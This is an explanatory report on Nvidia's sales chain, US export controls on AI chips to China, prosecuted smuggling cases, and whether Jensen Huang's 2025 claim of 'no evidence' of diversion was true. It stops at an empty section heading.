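# Nvidia's export compliance and its responsibility for diverted AI chips

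## How Nvidia's chips are sold and what the export rules forbid

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs most of the advanced chips that other companies use to train and run artificial intelligence. Since August 2022 the United States government has required a licence to send the most powerful of these chips to China, and it has granted very few. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules. Many chips have reached China anyway. US prosecutors have charged several groups with smuggling them, and members of Congress have pressed Nvidia about what it knew of its customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified on the subject before a Senate committee on 3 December 2026.

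Much of the dispute depends on who sold each chip to whom, and what the law required of the seller on the date of the sale.

### From Nvidia to the end user

Nvidia owns no chip factories. According to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and South Korea's Samsung produce the silicon wafers, and contractors such as Hon Hai and Wistron assemble, test and package the products. Most of this happens in Asia, so a chip can go from Taiwan to a data centre in Malaysia without entering the United States. US export rules still cover such a chip because they apply to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology.

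Nvidia sells the H100, the chip behind much of the AI boom of 2023 and 2024, to "direct customers", its term for companies that buy from Nvidia itself. Often the direct customer is a server maker, which combines the chip with others in a complete computer. The server maker sells the computer to a distributor or a system integrator (a firm that assembles and installs whole data-centre systems), which sells it to a company with a data centre. The end user is the organisation that finally has and runs the chip. If the end user is a cloud company, it rents out time on the computer to customers who never possess the chip.

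Nvidia has a contract with its direct customer. It is not a party to later resales, or to rental agreements between a cloud company and its clients. However, it also sells software licences for its chips, which can give it a separate agreement with a company much further down the supply chain. Big cloud companies and AI developers also buy chips directly from Nvidia.

Nvidia's accounts give some idea of how well it knows the buyers with whom it has no sales contract. In the fiscal year that ended on 25 January 2026, it took in $215.9 billion, of which two direct customers accounted for 22% and 14%. For indirect customers, who buy Nvidia products through another company, it gives only estimates, based on purchase orders, product specifications, its own sales data and other sources. It therefore has no simple record of who ended up with its chips, but it does have some information about them.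 In its *Annual Report on Form 10-K* (2025), which covers the previous fiscal year, Nvidia estimated that one indirect customer, buying mainly through integrators and distributors, made up at least a tenth of its revenue. Nvidia's engineers also work with some end users on their models and applications, often alongside the integrator, so the company may have dealt directly with a buyer even without a sales contract.

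### The country on the invoice

Sales figures based on billing addresses can mislead readers about where chips are used, and Singapore is the standard example. Nvidia reported $23.7 billion of revenue from customers with a billing address in Singapore for the fiscal year that ended on 26 January 2025. This was 18% of its total revenue, and up from $2.3 billion two years earlier. These figures could be misread as showing that Singapore, a city-state of six million people, had become either one of the world's largest users of AI chips or a transit point for chips going to China.

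A footnote to the same table gives a more ordinary explanation, which is that customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing and Nvidia almost always ships the products elsewhere. Shipments to Singapore came to less than 2% of the year's revenue, or under $2.6 billion, so at least $21 billion of goods invoiced there went to other countries. A multinational can easily run its Asian purchasing from one office, have a server maker in Taiwan take delivery, and install the finished machines on another continent.

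This makes the Singapore figure weak evidence of smuggling. The figure doesn't rule smuggling out either, since the footnote doesn't break down where the goods went. Shipping addresses would also be limited evidence. When Nvidia sells to a server maker, the chips may go first to a factory, and the factory's location doesn't show who will run the finished computer.

Nvidia now sorts revenue by where the direct customer has its head office, and it no longer lists Singapore separately. For fiscal 2025, customers outside the United States supplied 53% of revenue by billing address and 41% by head office. For fiscal 2026, the *Segment Information* note in the company's accounts puts revenue from customers based in China, including Hong Kong, at $19.7 billion. None of these tables shows how many AI chips are in China. The $19.7 billion covers every kind of product, including gaming chips that need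 no licence, and a customer with a head office in China may take delivery elsewhere.

### Which chips needed a licence, and when

The licence requirement has worked as a ban for the best chips, although exporters can apply for a licence. In February 2025 Nvidia reported that it had received no licences to ship its restricted products to China and that, as far as it understood, neither had its partners or customers.

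The table follows the two annual reports, with the exact date for the H20 from the quarterly results that Nvidia (2025) published that May.

| Chip | When it came to need a licence for China | Licences reported by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | August 2022 | None |
| H100 | August 2022 | None |
| H800 | 23 October 2023 | None |
| H20 | 9 April 2025 | Some from August 2025; about $60 million of sales |
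| H200 | From launch, under the October 2023 limits | One in February 2026, for small amounts; no sales yet |
| Blackwell (B200, GB200) | From launch, under the October 2023 limits | None |

The table includes the H800 and H20 because BIS defines the restricted chips largely by technical thresholds, such as total processing performance and the speed of the links between chips. BIS put such thresholds into its general regulations in October 2022, after the government's letter to Nvidia that August. Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, which it could sell in China without a licence. In October 2023 BIS tightened the thresholds, which then covered the H800 too. The new rule came with a grace period, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement applied immediately to the A100, A800, H100, H800 and L40S.

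Nvidia then released the H20, an even weaker chip, but it too became subject to a licence requirement. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in the quarter when the requirement began, and took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase commitments it now had little use for. Large numbers of Nvidia AI chips are therefore in China legally.

The October 2023 rule also extended the licence requirement to more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. It required a licence for sales to any buyer whose head office or ultimate parent company was in China or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the chips were going. Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand were not among the added countries, so a locally owned company there could buy an H100 without a licence.

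In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the "AI Diffusion" rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips almost worldwide after a 120-day delay. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and write a replacement. In February 2026 Nvidia still described the replacement's scope and timing as uncertain.

By then Nvidia considered itself "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market, only partly because of US restrictions. The Chinese government had also been discouraging Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's products, including those designed to meet the US rules. The February 2026 licence for the H200 allowed Nvidia to supply particular Chinese customers, but the company did not yet know whether China would let the chips in.

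### Diversion, smuggling and remote access

Diversion is the movement of a controlled chip to a place, user or use that the export rules forbid. It often begins with a lawful sale. If a Malaysian distributor buys H100 servers for a data centre in Kuala Lumpur and then sends them to Shenzhen without a licence, the diversion is the shipment to Shenzhen, which the rules treat as a re-export. Smuggling is diversion that someone conceals, for instance with false papers or a disguised shipment.

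Whether a chip in China was diverted depends on the model and the date. An H800 that arrived in September 2023 needed no licence, but one shipped to China that November did. The H20 has needed a licence since 9 April 2025, and some shipments since August 2025 have had one. The H100 has had no licence-free period since August 2022. A photograph of Nvidia chips in a Chinese laboratory is therefore weak evidence of diversion unless someone can establish which chips they are and when they arrived.

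Remote access means that a customer in one country uses chips in another over a network. The export regulations apply to "items", which BIS's *Definitions of Terms* limits to commodities, software and technology. Time on someone else's computer is a service, so it falls outside that definition. None of the controls in the table made it unlawful in itself for a Malaysian cloud company to rent H100s in Malaysia to a customer in Beijing, although separate rules can apply if the supplier knows that the work is for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

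Suppose a Chinese technology company wants to train a model on a thousand H100s in Malaysia. Under the ownership rule of October 2023, if its Malaysian subsidiary buys them without a licence, the sale breaks the rules even though no chip enters China. If an independent Malaysian company buys the same chips and rents them to the Chinese company, the arrangement may be legal. The Chinese company gets much the same computing power either way. Legality can therefore depend on whether a Southeast Asian cloud company is really independent, which can't be determined from an invoice.

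### What counts as knowledge

Some violations carry strict liability, which means an exporter can be penalised without being at fault. An exporter that ships an H100 to China without a licence has broken the rules even if it made an honest mistake about the model number, and BIS can impose a civil penalty. Criminal liability is much narrower, because prosecutors have to prove that the defendant acted wilfully, which roughly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations.

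In a typical diversion, Nvidia makes a lawful sale and a buyer further along makes the forbidden shipment. The earlier seller's liability then depends mostly on what it knew. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Could Soon Make More Use of High-Probability Knowledge Standard, Advisers Say* (2025) says a company can be liable if BIS shows that the company had reason to know a violation had happened, was under way or was about to happen. A trade lawyer and an industry consultant told the publication that a recent case against a semiconductor firm suggested BIS was preparing to use this standard more.

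BIS defines "knowledge" broadly. The term covers both "positive knowledge that the circumstance exists or is substantially certain to occur" and "an awareness of a high probability of its existence or future occurrence". Such awareness can be inferred from a person's "conscious disregard" of known facts or "willful avoidance of facts".

The definition depends on what the company was aware of, so it may not cover a company that was careless but really did not notice. In October 2004, BIS proposed a broader definition in *Revised "Knowledge" Definition, Revision of "Red Flags" Guidance and Safe Harbor* (2004), which would have added a "reasonable person" standard and replaced "high probability" with "more likely than not". A company would then have had more trouble arguing that it missed what a sensible exporter would have seen, and a probability just above one half would have been enough.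 The regulations in force in August 2026 still used "high probability". They also leave open whose knowledge counts as the company's, which is a problem if a salesperson has doubts about a customer and the executives who approve the deal never hear of them.

In practice the argument is usually about warning signs, or "red flags". BIS tells exporters to look into abnormal circumstances that suggest an improper buyer, use or destination. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, set out this guidance in a letter to Nvidia's general counsel and audit committee chair, published in June (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). An exporter that finds a red flag, cannot explain it and goes ahead anyway risks BIS treating it as having had knowledge. Deliberately ignoring bad news can also count against the exporter when BIS sets a penalty. Warren also pointed out that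 a company can violate the rules by causing or aiding someone else's violation.

In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told the committee he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to a customer that it "believed was diverting or would divert chips to China". He also described a global team that evaluates potential sales and looks for red flags. If he is right about what Nvidia believed, his statement is a strong answer to a charge of wilful wrongdoing, but a weaker one under the BIS definition of knowledge, because a company can be aware of a high probability that a customer is diverting chips without believing that it is.

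## Nvidia's claim that there was no evidence of diversion

In Taipei on 17 May 2025, Huang told a reporter, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." That went much further than his written statement to the Senate in December 2026, which concerned what Nvidia believed about its customers. In March 2026 Warren and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican on the same committee, asked the Commerce Department to determine whether such remarks had been false or misleading. Huang told the committee at a hearing in December that his statements were truthful. He also said he believed that people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia's chips.

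Whether those answers are compatible depends on exactly what he had claimed. Both sides have switched between four claims about diversion.

### Four claims about diversion

| Claim | What would make it false | What could still be the case if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| There was no diversion | A single controlled chip reaching China without the licence it needed | Mistaken reports of diversion |
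| There is no evidence of diversion | Credible evidence in anyone's hands, including a newspaper's or a prosecutor's | Diversion that nobody has noticed |
| Nvidia has found no diversion | A finding by Nvidia's own staff | Diversion that others found, or that Nvidia never looked for |
| Nvidia did not believe a certain customer was diverting chips | The responsible people at Nvidia believing that it was | Diversion by that customer, even with strong evidence of it |

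Suppose a distributor in Kuala Lumpur sends 500 H100s to Shenzhen in March, and a newspaper publishes the shipping records in April. Nvidia asks the distributor about the story and accepts its denial. In May, it would be false to say that there was no diversion or that there is no evidence of it. Nvidia could still accurately say that it had found no diversion and did not believe the distributor was responsible. It might then deserve criticism for a poor investigation, but not for saying something untrue.

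A claim that there is "no evidence" covers everyone's information. A company can check its own files and report what is in them, but it can't rule out evidence elsewhere without looking at what journalists, courts and governments have. Careful spokespeople therefore usually say they are "not aware of" any.

Evidence can also fall short of proof. A criminal charge doesn't prove that the defendant did anything, but prosecutors normally need some evidence to bring one. If Huang meant that nobody had proved diversion in court, his claim was easier to defend in May 2025 than it would have been a year later, but he said there was no evidence.

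### What Nvidia said between May 2025 and December 2026

Huang made the Taipei remark to Bloomberg News a few days after travelling to the Middle East with President Trump's delegation. He was welcoming the administration's recent decision to drop the AI Diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had designed partly to stop chips from reaching China through other countries. According to *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China* (Droulers, 2025), Huang gave two reasons for his confidence: the hardware is too big to smuggle easily, and buyers know diversion is forbidden and want to keep buying from Nvidia, so "they monitor themselves very carefully".

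Huang seems to have inferred from the size of the machines and the incentives of the customers that there was no evidence of diversion. Those are reasons to think diversion unlikely, but it doesn't follow that there is no evidence of it. In the remarks that Droulers reported, Huang didn't say that anyone had looked for diverted chips and found none. The point about incentives is also much stronger for some buyers than for others. A large cloud company that needs new chips every year has a lot to lose if Nvidia cuts it off, but someone who sets up a shell company to make one purchase has very little to lose.

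Huang continued to give assurances that autumn. The lawyer and commentator Kuo (2026) lists two of them in *Jensen Huang's Lawyers Are Groaning After Yesterday*, a hostile account of the December testimony. Huang told a Fox News podcast that smuggling was incredibly hard to pull off, and he assured Bloomberg that Nvidia had chased down every concern. The Bloomberg assurance implies that there had been concerns. Unlike the Taipei remark, it is about Nvidia's own investigations, so Nvidia's records could confirm or refute it.

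Huang also told investors, in October 2025, that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero. Warren quoted a later version of the claim, that the share had "dropped to zero", in a June 2026 letter to Nvidia. In the accompanying press release, the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Probes NVIDIA's Compliance With Export Control Laws and Regulations* (2026), her office said that recent smuggling cases undermined the claim.

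If Nvidia's "zero" market share in China means its own sales of AI chips to Chinese data centres, the claim was roughly right after April 2025, apart from about $60 million of licensed H20 sales. Smuggled chips don't count towards that share, because Nvidia attributes each sale to its direct customer, wherever the server ends up. But a listener could easily take "zero" to mean that Chinese companies had stopped getting Nvidia chips, and the smuggling cases do contradict that.

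Nvidia's responses to prosecutions were more careful than its chief executive's remarks. In August 2025, US prosecutors charged two people in California with illegally exporting Nvidia chips to China. A company spokesperson said the case showed that "smuggling is a nonstarter" and added that diverted products would get no service, support or updates. After a larger case that December, Nvidia said that even small sales of older chips on the second-hand market face strict scrutiny. In March 2026, when prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, it again said that it gives no support to diverted systems. These replies are about whether smuggling pays and how hard it is. They neither deny that people try it nor correct what Huang had said in Taipei.

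The change came in the first days of December 2026. On 1 December the heads of two House committees, Foreign Affairs and the select committee on China, questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. There are three accounts of what he conceded, and they differ:

- The Republican majority wrote that evening that Huang had seen reports of smuggling and "did not deny it". This is from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026).
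- Representative Greg Meeks, a Democrat, said Huang "now agrees that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China", according to Bloomberg's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026).
- Three days later the chairmen released the transcript and pointed readers to the pages where, in their summary, Huang admits after repeated questions that there is evidence of smuggling. That summary is in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026).

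Admitting to having seen a report is a smaller concession than agreeing that it is right. Meeks's version is the strongest of the three and the closest to what Huang then said in public.

At the Senate hearing on 3 December, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, asked whether Megaspeed or anyone else was smuggling. Megaspeed is a data-centre company in Singapore that used to be a large Nvidia customer. US authorities suspect it of diverting chips, which it denies. Huang replied that he regretfully believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", as transcribed in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* by the newsletter Decoding Fox News (2026). He described a long supply chain with "sources of leakages" and said that Nvidia could comply fully with the law and still need the government's help. This was his first public acknowledgement of smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned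 from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

Huang accepted that smuggling happens, but placed it further down the supply chain than Nvidia's own sales. He did not say that Nvidia had sold to a smuggler, and he did not explain when or why he had changed his mind. In his written statement that day, he gave only a hint, writing that he had "come to recognize that no company alone can stop smuggling".

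### The criminal cases

Prosecutors did not accuse Nvidia in any of the cases below. The last column gives the position on the date each case became public. Where someone has only been charged, the method described is alleged.

| Made public | Where | Method | Sum | Position on that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 February 2025 | Singapore | Three men allegedly lied to server suppliers about who would use the servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips | About $390 million | Three charged with fraud |
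| 20 November 2025 | Florida | Four people allegedly bought chips through a front company and sent them, or tried to send them, to China through Malaysia and Thailand | About $3.9 million in payments from China | Four charged |
| 8 December 2025 | Texas | A network bought H100s and H200s and used false labels and shipping papers to hide what they were and where they were going | At least $160 million, including attempted exports | One company and its owner had pleaded guilty in October; two more men charged |
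| 19 March 2026 | New York | Three people linked to Super Micro allegedly sent servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia, with dummy servers to fool inspectors | $510 million or $2.5 billion, depending on what one counts | Three charged |

The Texas case matters most for the claim that there was no diversion because it led to guilty pleas, not just a prosecutor's allegations. The pleas concern exports and attempted exports between October 2024 and May 2025, so some diversion had taken place by the time Huang spoke in Taipei, whether or not he knew about it.

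The case matters much less for the claim that there was no evidence, because the public learned of it only in December 2025. The same goes for the cases in Florida and New York. The Taipei remark can fairly be judged only on the evidence available on 17 May 2025, and of the cases in the table, only the Singapore one was known by then. More evidence was available when Huang gave his assurances that autumn. In July, the *Financial Times* had estimated that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's advanced chips reached China in the three months after the Trump administration tightened the controls, and the California arrests had followed in August.

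The Singapore charges are good evidence that buyers lied to suppliers about end users, but they were incomplete evidence of diversion to China. A government minister said in March 2025 that the servers had gone from Singapore to Malaysia, and that the authorities did not yet know whether Malaysia was their final destination. Still, a person who lies about who will use a server usually has a reason, and evading the export controls was an obvious one. Huang could easily have known about the investigation, which Droulers mentioned in the same article that carried his denial.

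Prosecutors in the Super Micro case say that the company in Southeast Asia bought a total of about $2.5 billion of servers from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. They say that $510 million of these servers, assembled in the United States, went on to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The $510 million covers only those weeks, so it is only part of the alleged diversion.

Confusing the two leads to errors in both directions. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO's smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) described the charge as smuggling "billions of dollars worth of AI servers into China", which treats all of the sales as smuggled. Warren and Banks's letter treated $510 million as the size of the whole scheme. Warren's June letter (Senate Banking Committee, 2026) then asked Nvidia about unlawful diversion "totaling billions of dollars". The sums listed in her press release total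 less than $700 million, so reaching billions requires counting the larger Super Micro figure or adding estimates from outside the courts.

If the allegations in the New York case are right, half a billion dollars' worth of servers left for China in the few weeks before Huang said there was no evidence of any diversion. The timing is awkward for him, but it is little evidence of dishonesty unless someone at Nvidia knew about the shipments. Reuters also noted that the Super Micro co-founder among the three defendants had been photographed near Huang at an Nvidia conference in the same week as the charges. This is very weak evidence of anything, because Super Micro was a major customer and its senior people would be expected to attend.

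### Whether the Taipei remark covered only Grace Blackwell systems

One possible defence of the May 2025 remark is that Huang was talking about Nvidia's newest product. Right after saying there was no evidence of any diversion, he said, "These are massive systems. The Grace Blackwell system is nearly two tons". The largest version of Grace Blackwell fills a rack with 72 Blackwell AI chips and 36 Grace processors. Grace Blackwell was new and scarce in May 2025. If Huang meant only that nobody had found one of these racks in China, he may well have been right.

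The context gives this reading some support. Huang had just come back from a trip about selling new systems to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the argument over the AI Diffusion rule was largely about what such buyers would do with them. "These" can't sensibly refer to every Nvidia AI chip, because Nvidia also sold the H100 as a card that a person can hold in two hands, and server makers put eight H100s in a machine that fits on a pallet.

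The wording counts against this narrow reading, though. Huang said "any AI chip diversion", without limiting it to a product or period, and only then mentioned Grace Blackwell's weight. This reads most naturally as a general claim followed by a reason for it. The reason is poor because it covers only the largest machines, but that doesn't make the claim itself narrow. Droulers also understood him broadly, reporting in her opening sentence that Huang said there was no evidence of Nvidia's "prized semiconductors being diverted to the Chinese market".

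Huang could have settled this in his December 2026 testimony by saying that he had meant only Grace Blackwell, but the published accounts don't show him doing so. The House committee's majority says members repeatedly asked him whether he stood by the remark, and that he refused to answer and instead pointed to Nvidia's "strong" compliance procedures. When Warren raised the remark in the Senate, Huang talked about Megaspeed.

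Even if the remark was true of Grace Blackwell racks, it would also soon have stopped working as a general reassurance that Blackwell chips could not get to China. According to Warren and Banks, the Super Micro defendants are accused of selling B200s as well as H200s to buyers in China. The B200 is a Blackwell chip that server makers can install in ordinary eight-chip machines, without the two-ton rack.

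### Whether the statements misled anyone

On 23 March 2026, four days after the Super Micro charges, Warren and Banks wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that Huang's remarks had contradicted reporting available at the time and had "potentially misled U.S. officials" (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). They said the claim of no evidence appeared to be part of a public relations effort to protect Nvidia's export licences. They asked Lutnick to pause and review the licences for Nvidia's advanced chips, and to determine whether statements by the company's leaders had been materially false or had influenced licensing decisions.

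The senators cited three facts against the Taipei remark. The strongest is the Singapore investigation. The second is that Malaysia's imports of AI chips had risen by more than 3,000% in a year. This has the same weakness as the Singapore invoices, since Malaysia was building many data centres and import figures don't show what left the country afterwards. The third is a *Wall Street Journal* report about Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with hard drives. It isn't evidence of diversion, because the engineers were taking data to chips that stayed in Malaysia, a form of offshore computing that may have been legal.

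Better evidence had already appeared in *The New York Times*. Warren told the hearing that smuggling had been a front-page story there before Huang denied that there was evidence of it. In August 2024, the newspaper published an investigation in which a Chinese trader described shipping servers with more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips from Hong Kong to the mainland, in a deal worth $103 million. A seller's own account of a particular transaction is evidence, even though traders exaggerate and Nvidia might have doubted this one. Together with the Singapore charges, it means that Huang's statement that there was no evidence was false when he made it.

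Huang's false statement was a lie only if he knew it was false, or at least didn't believe it. The senators have less evidence of this than of the statement's falsity, and most of it comes from Huang himself. NPR reported that he told them he first learned in 2024 of a US government investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. According to Kuo, Senator Mike Rounds read into the record that Commerce Department investigators had asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, the month of the Taipei remark. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that June.

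Kuo thinks this means Huang either knew about the warning signs and publicly denied them, or vouched for Nvidia's supply chain for a year without checking with the company's lawyers. Another possibility is that Huang knew investigators were asking questions, assumed they would find nothing, and didn't consider an open investigation to be evidence. Executives often see inquiries end without charges. This would make him overconfident and careless with his words, but not a liar. That explanation is much harder to believe for the assurances he gave that autumn, after Nvidia had cut Megaspeed off.

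When Warren challenged Huang's statement about whether there was evidence of diversion by anybody, Huang defended a belief about one customer. "It was not a lie," he told Warren, according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. "It is my belief that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China." Even if that belief was sincere and correct, it would not make his Taipei remark any truer, because the Texas network and the men charged in Singapore are separate matters.

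Warren's questions weren't precise either. When she pressed Huang on whether the statement was true, he answered: "I made statements that were truthful". She then asked whether he was testifying that he "knew every chip was not getting diverted to China", according to the wording the journalist Rupar (2026) posted during the hearing. Nobody could know that about every chip, and Huang had not claimed to in Taipei. He would have found it harder to avoid a question about what he had known in May 2025 about the Singapore charges, and whether he counted them as evidence. Warren also told the committee that he had lied about smuggling by "swearing there was no evidence of it", but he was not under oath in 2025. He was under oath in December 2026, so his claim then that his statements were truthful may matter more legally than the statements themselves.

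The charge that Huang misled officials also requires that someone in government relied on what he said. The timing makes this possible, since Nvidia was seeking permission to sell to China in 2025 and the first H20 licences came that August. But the Commerce Department's own investigators were looking into Megaspeed before Huang spoke, and they had little need to learn about diversion from a newspaper interview. Warren herself said at the hearing that the department had "reportedly muzzled" them. If so, the officials who approved the licences could have asked their own staff, and the department is at least as much at fault as Huang. Statements that Nvidia made in licence applications or private meetings would be more serious evidence than a remark to the press, and the senators asked Lutnick to examine those too.

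Warren also accused Huang of lying to investors. To prove securities fraud, someone would have to show that his statement was false and mattered to a reasonable investor, that he knew it was false or was reckless about it, and that investors lost money as a result. The sums in the prosecutions are small compared with Nvidia's sales. Even the whole $2.5 billion of business in the Super Micro case is only about 0.7% of the roughly $346 billion that Nvidia took in over the two fiscal years ending in January 2026. That could change if Megaspeed turned out to have diverted a large part of its purchases, since Kuo cites a Reuters report of $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware. But an investor might reasonably care about even a small amount of smuggling if it could cause Nvidia to lose its export licences, which is what Warren and Banks were asking for.

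The chairmen of the two House committees accused Huang of "willful blindness". By their count, the transcript of his interview contains 138 uses of "I do not recall" and 122 of "I don't know". In 11 hours of questions, a chief executive of a company of Nvidia's size will honestly not know many of the answers, but these replies are hard to square with Huang's earlier certainty. He also testified repeatedly that he relied on Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, who was responsible for export compliance and for checking customers. If so, anyone would have had to ask Teter's department before saying publicly that there was no evidence, and Huang's published testimony doesn't show whether he did.

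The government's own documents are the most likely to settle what Nvidia knew. According to *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026), Huang's defence is that Nvidia didn't know, and a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department letters that would show what the department told the company. If a letter from before 17 May 2025 named a customer and described a suspected diversion, it would be very hard to keep calling the Taipei remark an honest mistake. If the department only asked for sales records and gave no reason, Huang could more plausibly claim that he believed what he said.

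## The argument that smuggling at scale would not work

Nvidia has also argued that smuggling its chips in large numbers makes little practical sense. Huang and the company's spokespeople made the argument in pieces during 2025. Put together, it has four steps:

1. Nvidia's newest systems weigh nearly two tons, so smugglers can't hide them.
2. A large cluster (many chips linked to work as one computer) needs service, software and support from Nvidia, which gives none for diverted products.
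3. A data centre built from smuggled parts is therefore a bad investment.
4. Few buyers knowingly make bad investments, so large-scale smuggling is unlikely.

Huang made the first point in Taipei, and spokespeople made the second and third in reply to press reports and prosecutions. The fourth is the natural conclusion from the other three, and Huang came close to stating it when he called smuggling incredibly hard to pull off. All four points are about what is likely, so Nvidia could make them without investigating any shipment, and they count for little against good evidence that particular shipments took place.

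### Size and weight

Huang said in Taipei that nobody would be putting a Grace Blackwell system in a pocket or a backpack. In a longer version of the remark, published in Tom's Hardware's *There’s no evidence of any AI chip diversion*, he called Nvidia's data-centre chips "massive" and said the systems were "fairly easy to keep track of".

He was right about the full rack, but most of the reported smuggling involves smaller units. A machine with eight B200s is about the size of a large suitcase and weighs around 150 kg, according to the Indian magazine *Swarajya*'s summary of a July 2025 *Financial Times* investigation. Two people can move one with a trolley. Traders also sell single cards. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Washington think tank CNAS, reports finding 57 listings for restricted servers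 and 75 for individual cards on three Chinese online marketplaces.

Moving a cluster in luggage would still be impractical. The eight-chip machine weighs about 19 kg per chip, and the Grace Blackwell rack, which has 72 AI chips, weighs about 25 kg per chip. A thousand chips would therefore weigh roughly 20 to 25 tonnes, depending on the system, which is far too much for couriers with suitcases but only about one lorry-load of freight.

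People who smuggle by freight need papers that misstate what is on a pallet or where it is going, but they don't need to hide the pallet itself. According to Grunewald and Fist, most of the Chinese sellers whom journalists interviewed said they used overseas shell companies and simple tricks such as labelling shipments as tea or toys. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposed digital waybills to reduce this kind of fraud. A two-ton system weighs about as much as a large car, and Tom's Hardware pointed out that criminals smuggle stolen cars and SUVs across borders.

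The *Financial Times* estimated that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's chips entered China in three months. The Taiwanese technology newspaper Digitimes gives the black-market price of an eight-B200 machine as $420,000 to $490,000. If the whole trade had consisted of these machines, there would have been between 2,000 and 2,400 of them, or about 25 a day. Each day's machines would have weighed less than four tonnes, so a single lorry could have carried them.

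Size does make the largest systems harder to divert. A Grace Blackwell rack is liquid-cooled and needs a building prepared for it, so it is harder to install in a rented room than an ordinary B200 server.

### The baby bumps and the lobsters

The argument about weight first drew wide attention in a dispute between Nvidia and Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, over the AI Diffusion rule. The rule was due to take effect on 15 May 2025.

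Nvidia stood to lose sales. In January it had called the rule "unprecedented and misguided", according to Maginative's *Anthropic Backs US AI Chip Export Controls with Key Recommendations*. Nvidia and Microsoft had then spent months trying to persuade the Trump administration to overhaul chip export policy, according to The National's *How lobsters and prosthetic baby bumps entered the AI chip export debate* (2025). Nvidia had also just announced a $5.5 billion charge because of the new licence requirement for the H20, as Fortune (2025) reported. The charge it finally took was $1 billion smaller.

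On 29 April, Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) asked the Commerce Department to keep the Diffusion rule and tighten it. The company applauded the H20 restriction. It also wanted the department to lower the limit on orders that could go ahead without review. The rule set that limit at about 1,700 H100s, worth roughly $40 million, for buyers in most countries.

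Anthropic had a commercial interest too. It competes with Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, which the rule was meant to hold back. It also needs chips, and it told the department that limited supply was constraining American AI companies. Chips that Nvidia couldn't sell abroad would be easier for American customers to get.

The submission said that some smugglers had got round export controls by hiding processors in "prosthetic baby bumps", and others by packing GPUs, the type of chip Nvidia makes, "alongside live lobsters". Anthropic repeated both examples the next day in its blog post *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025). According to Fortune, an Nvidia spokesperson replied that American firms should concentrate on innovation instead of telling "tall tales" about people smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in such ways. TechRepublic's *Lobsters, Prosthetics, AI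 Chips Smuggling … Oh My!* (2025) reported that Nvidia also said America could not "manipulate regulators" to win in AI.

Both stories come from real customs cases. Anthropic's footnote for the baby bump cites a December 2022 article about a woman who faked a pregnancy to smuggle more than 200 Intel Alder Lake processors, which are chips for ordinary personal computers. In the other case, officers stopped a private car leaving Hong Kong for the mainland on 28 April 2023. The car was supposed to be empty, but Hong Kong Customs (2023) reported finding 280 kg of live lobsters and 70 "high-value computer display cards" in the boot, together worth about HK$600,000 (roughly US$76,500).

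The display cards were about ten years old, according to PC Gamer's *Two men are facing jail time after trying to smuggle GPUs*. The Armenian site NEWS.am, relaying a report in The Verge, said they appeared to be Quadros, a line of Nvidia graphics cards from the mid-2010s. So someone probably did try to smuggle Nvidia GPUs with live lobsters, and "tall tales" was unfair to that extent. But neither load contained AI chips or anything else near the thresholds in the US rules. The smugglers were more likely trying to avoid import taxes, and Anthropic was wrong to use the two cases as examples of people evading export controls.

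Some of Anthropic's examples that looked more serious were also weak. In its submission, Anthropic cited an operation that sent 53,000 banned American chips to China through a South Korean company for $12 million in total, or about $226 a chip. An H100 costs tens of thousands of dollars. Anthropic also said Singaporean prosecutors had alleged a $390 million scheme to supply DeepSeek, a claim that went well beyond the fraud charges they had brought.

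But Nvidia answered only the two silliest examples. Anthropic had also described Chinese companies setting up shell companies in third countries, and cited reporting by the technology publication The Information on smuggling deals worth more than $100 million each. The size and weight of a server don't prevent this kind of smuggling, because a shell company can order servers by the pallet and have a freight company deliver them. Nvidia got the outcome it wanted on the Diffusion rule later that month.

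### Running a data centre without Nvidia's help

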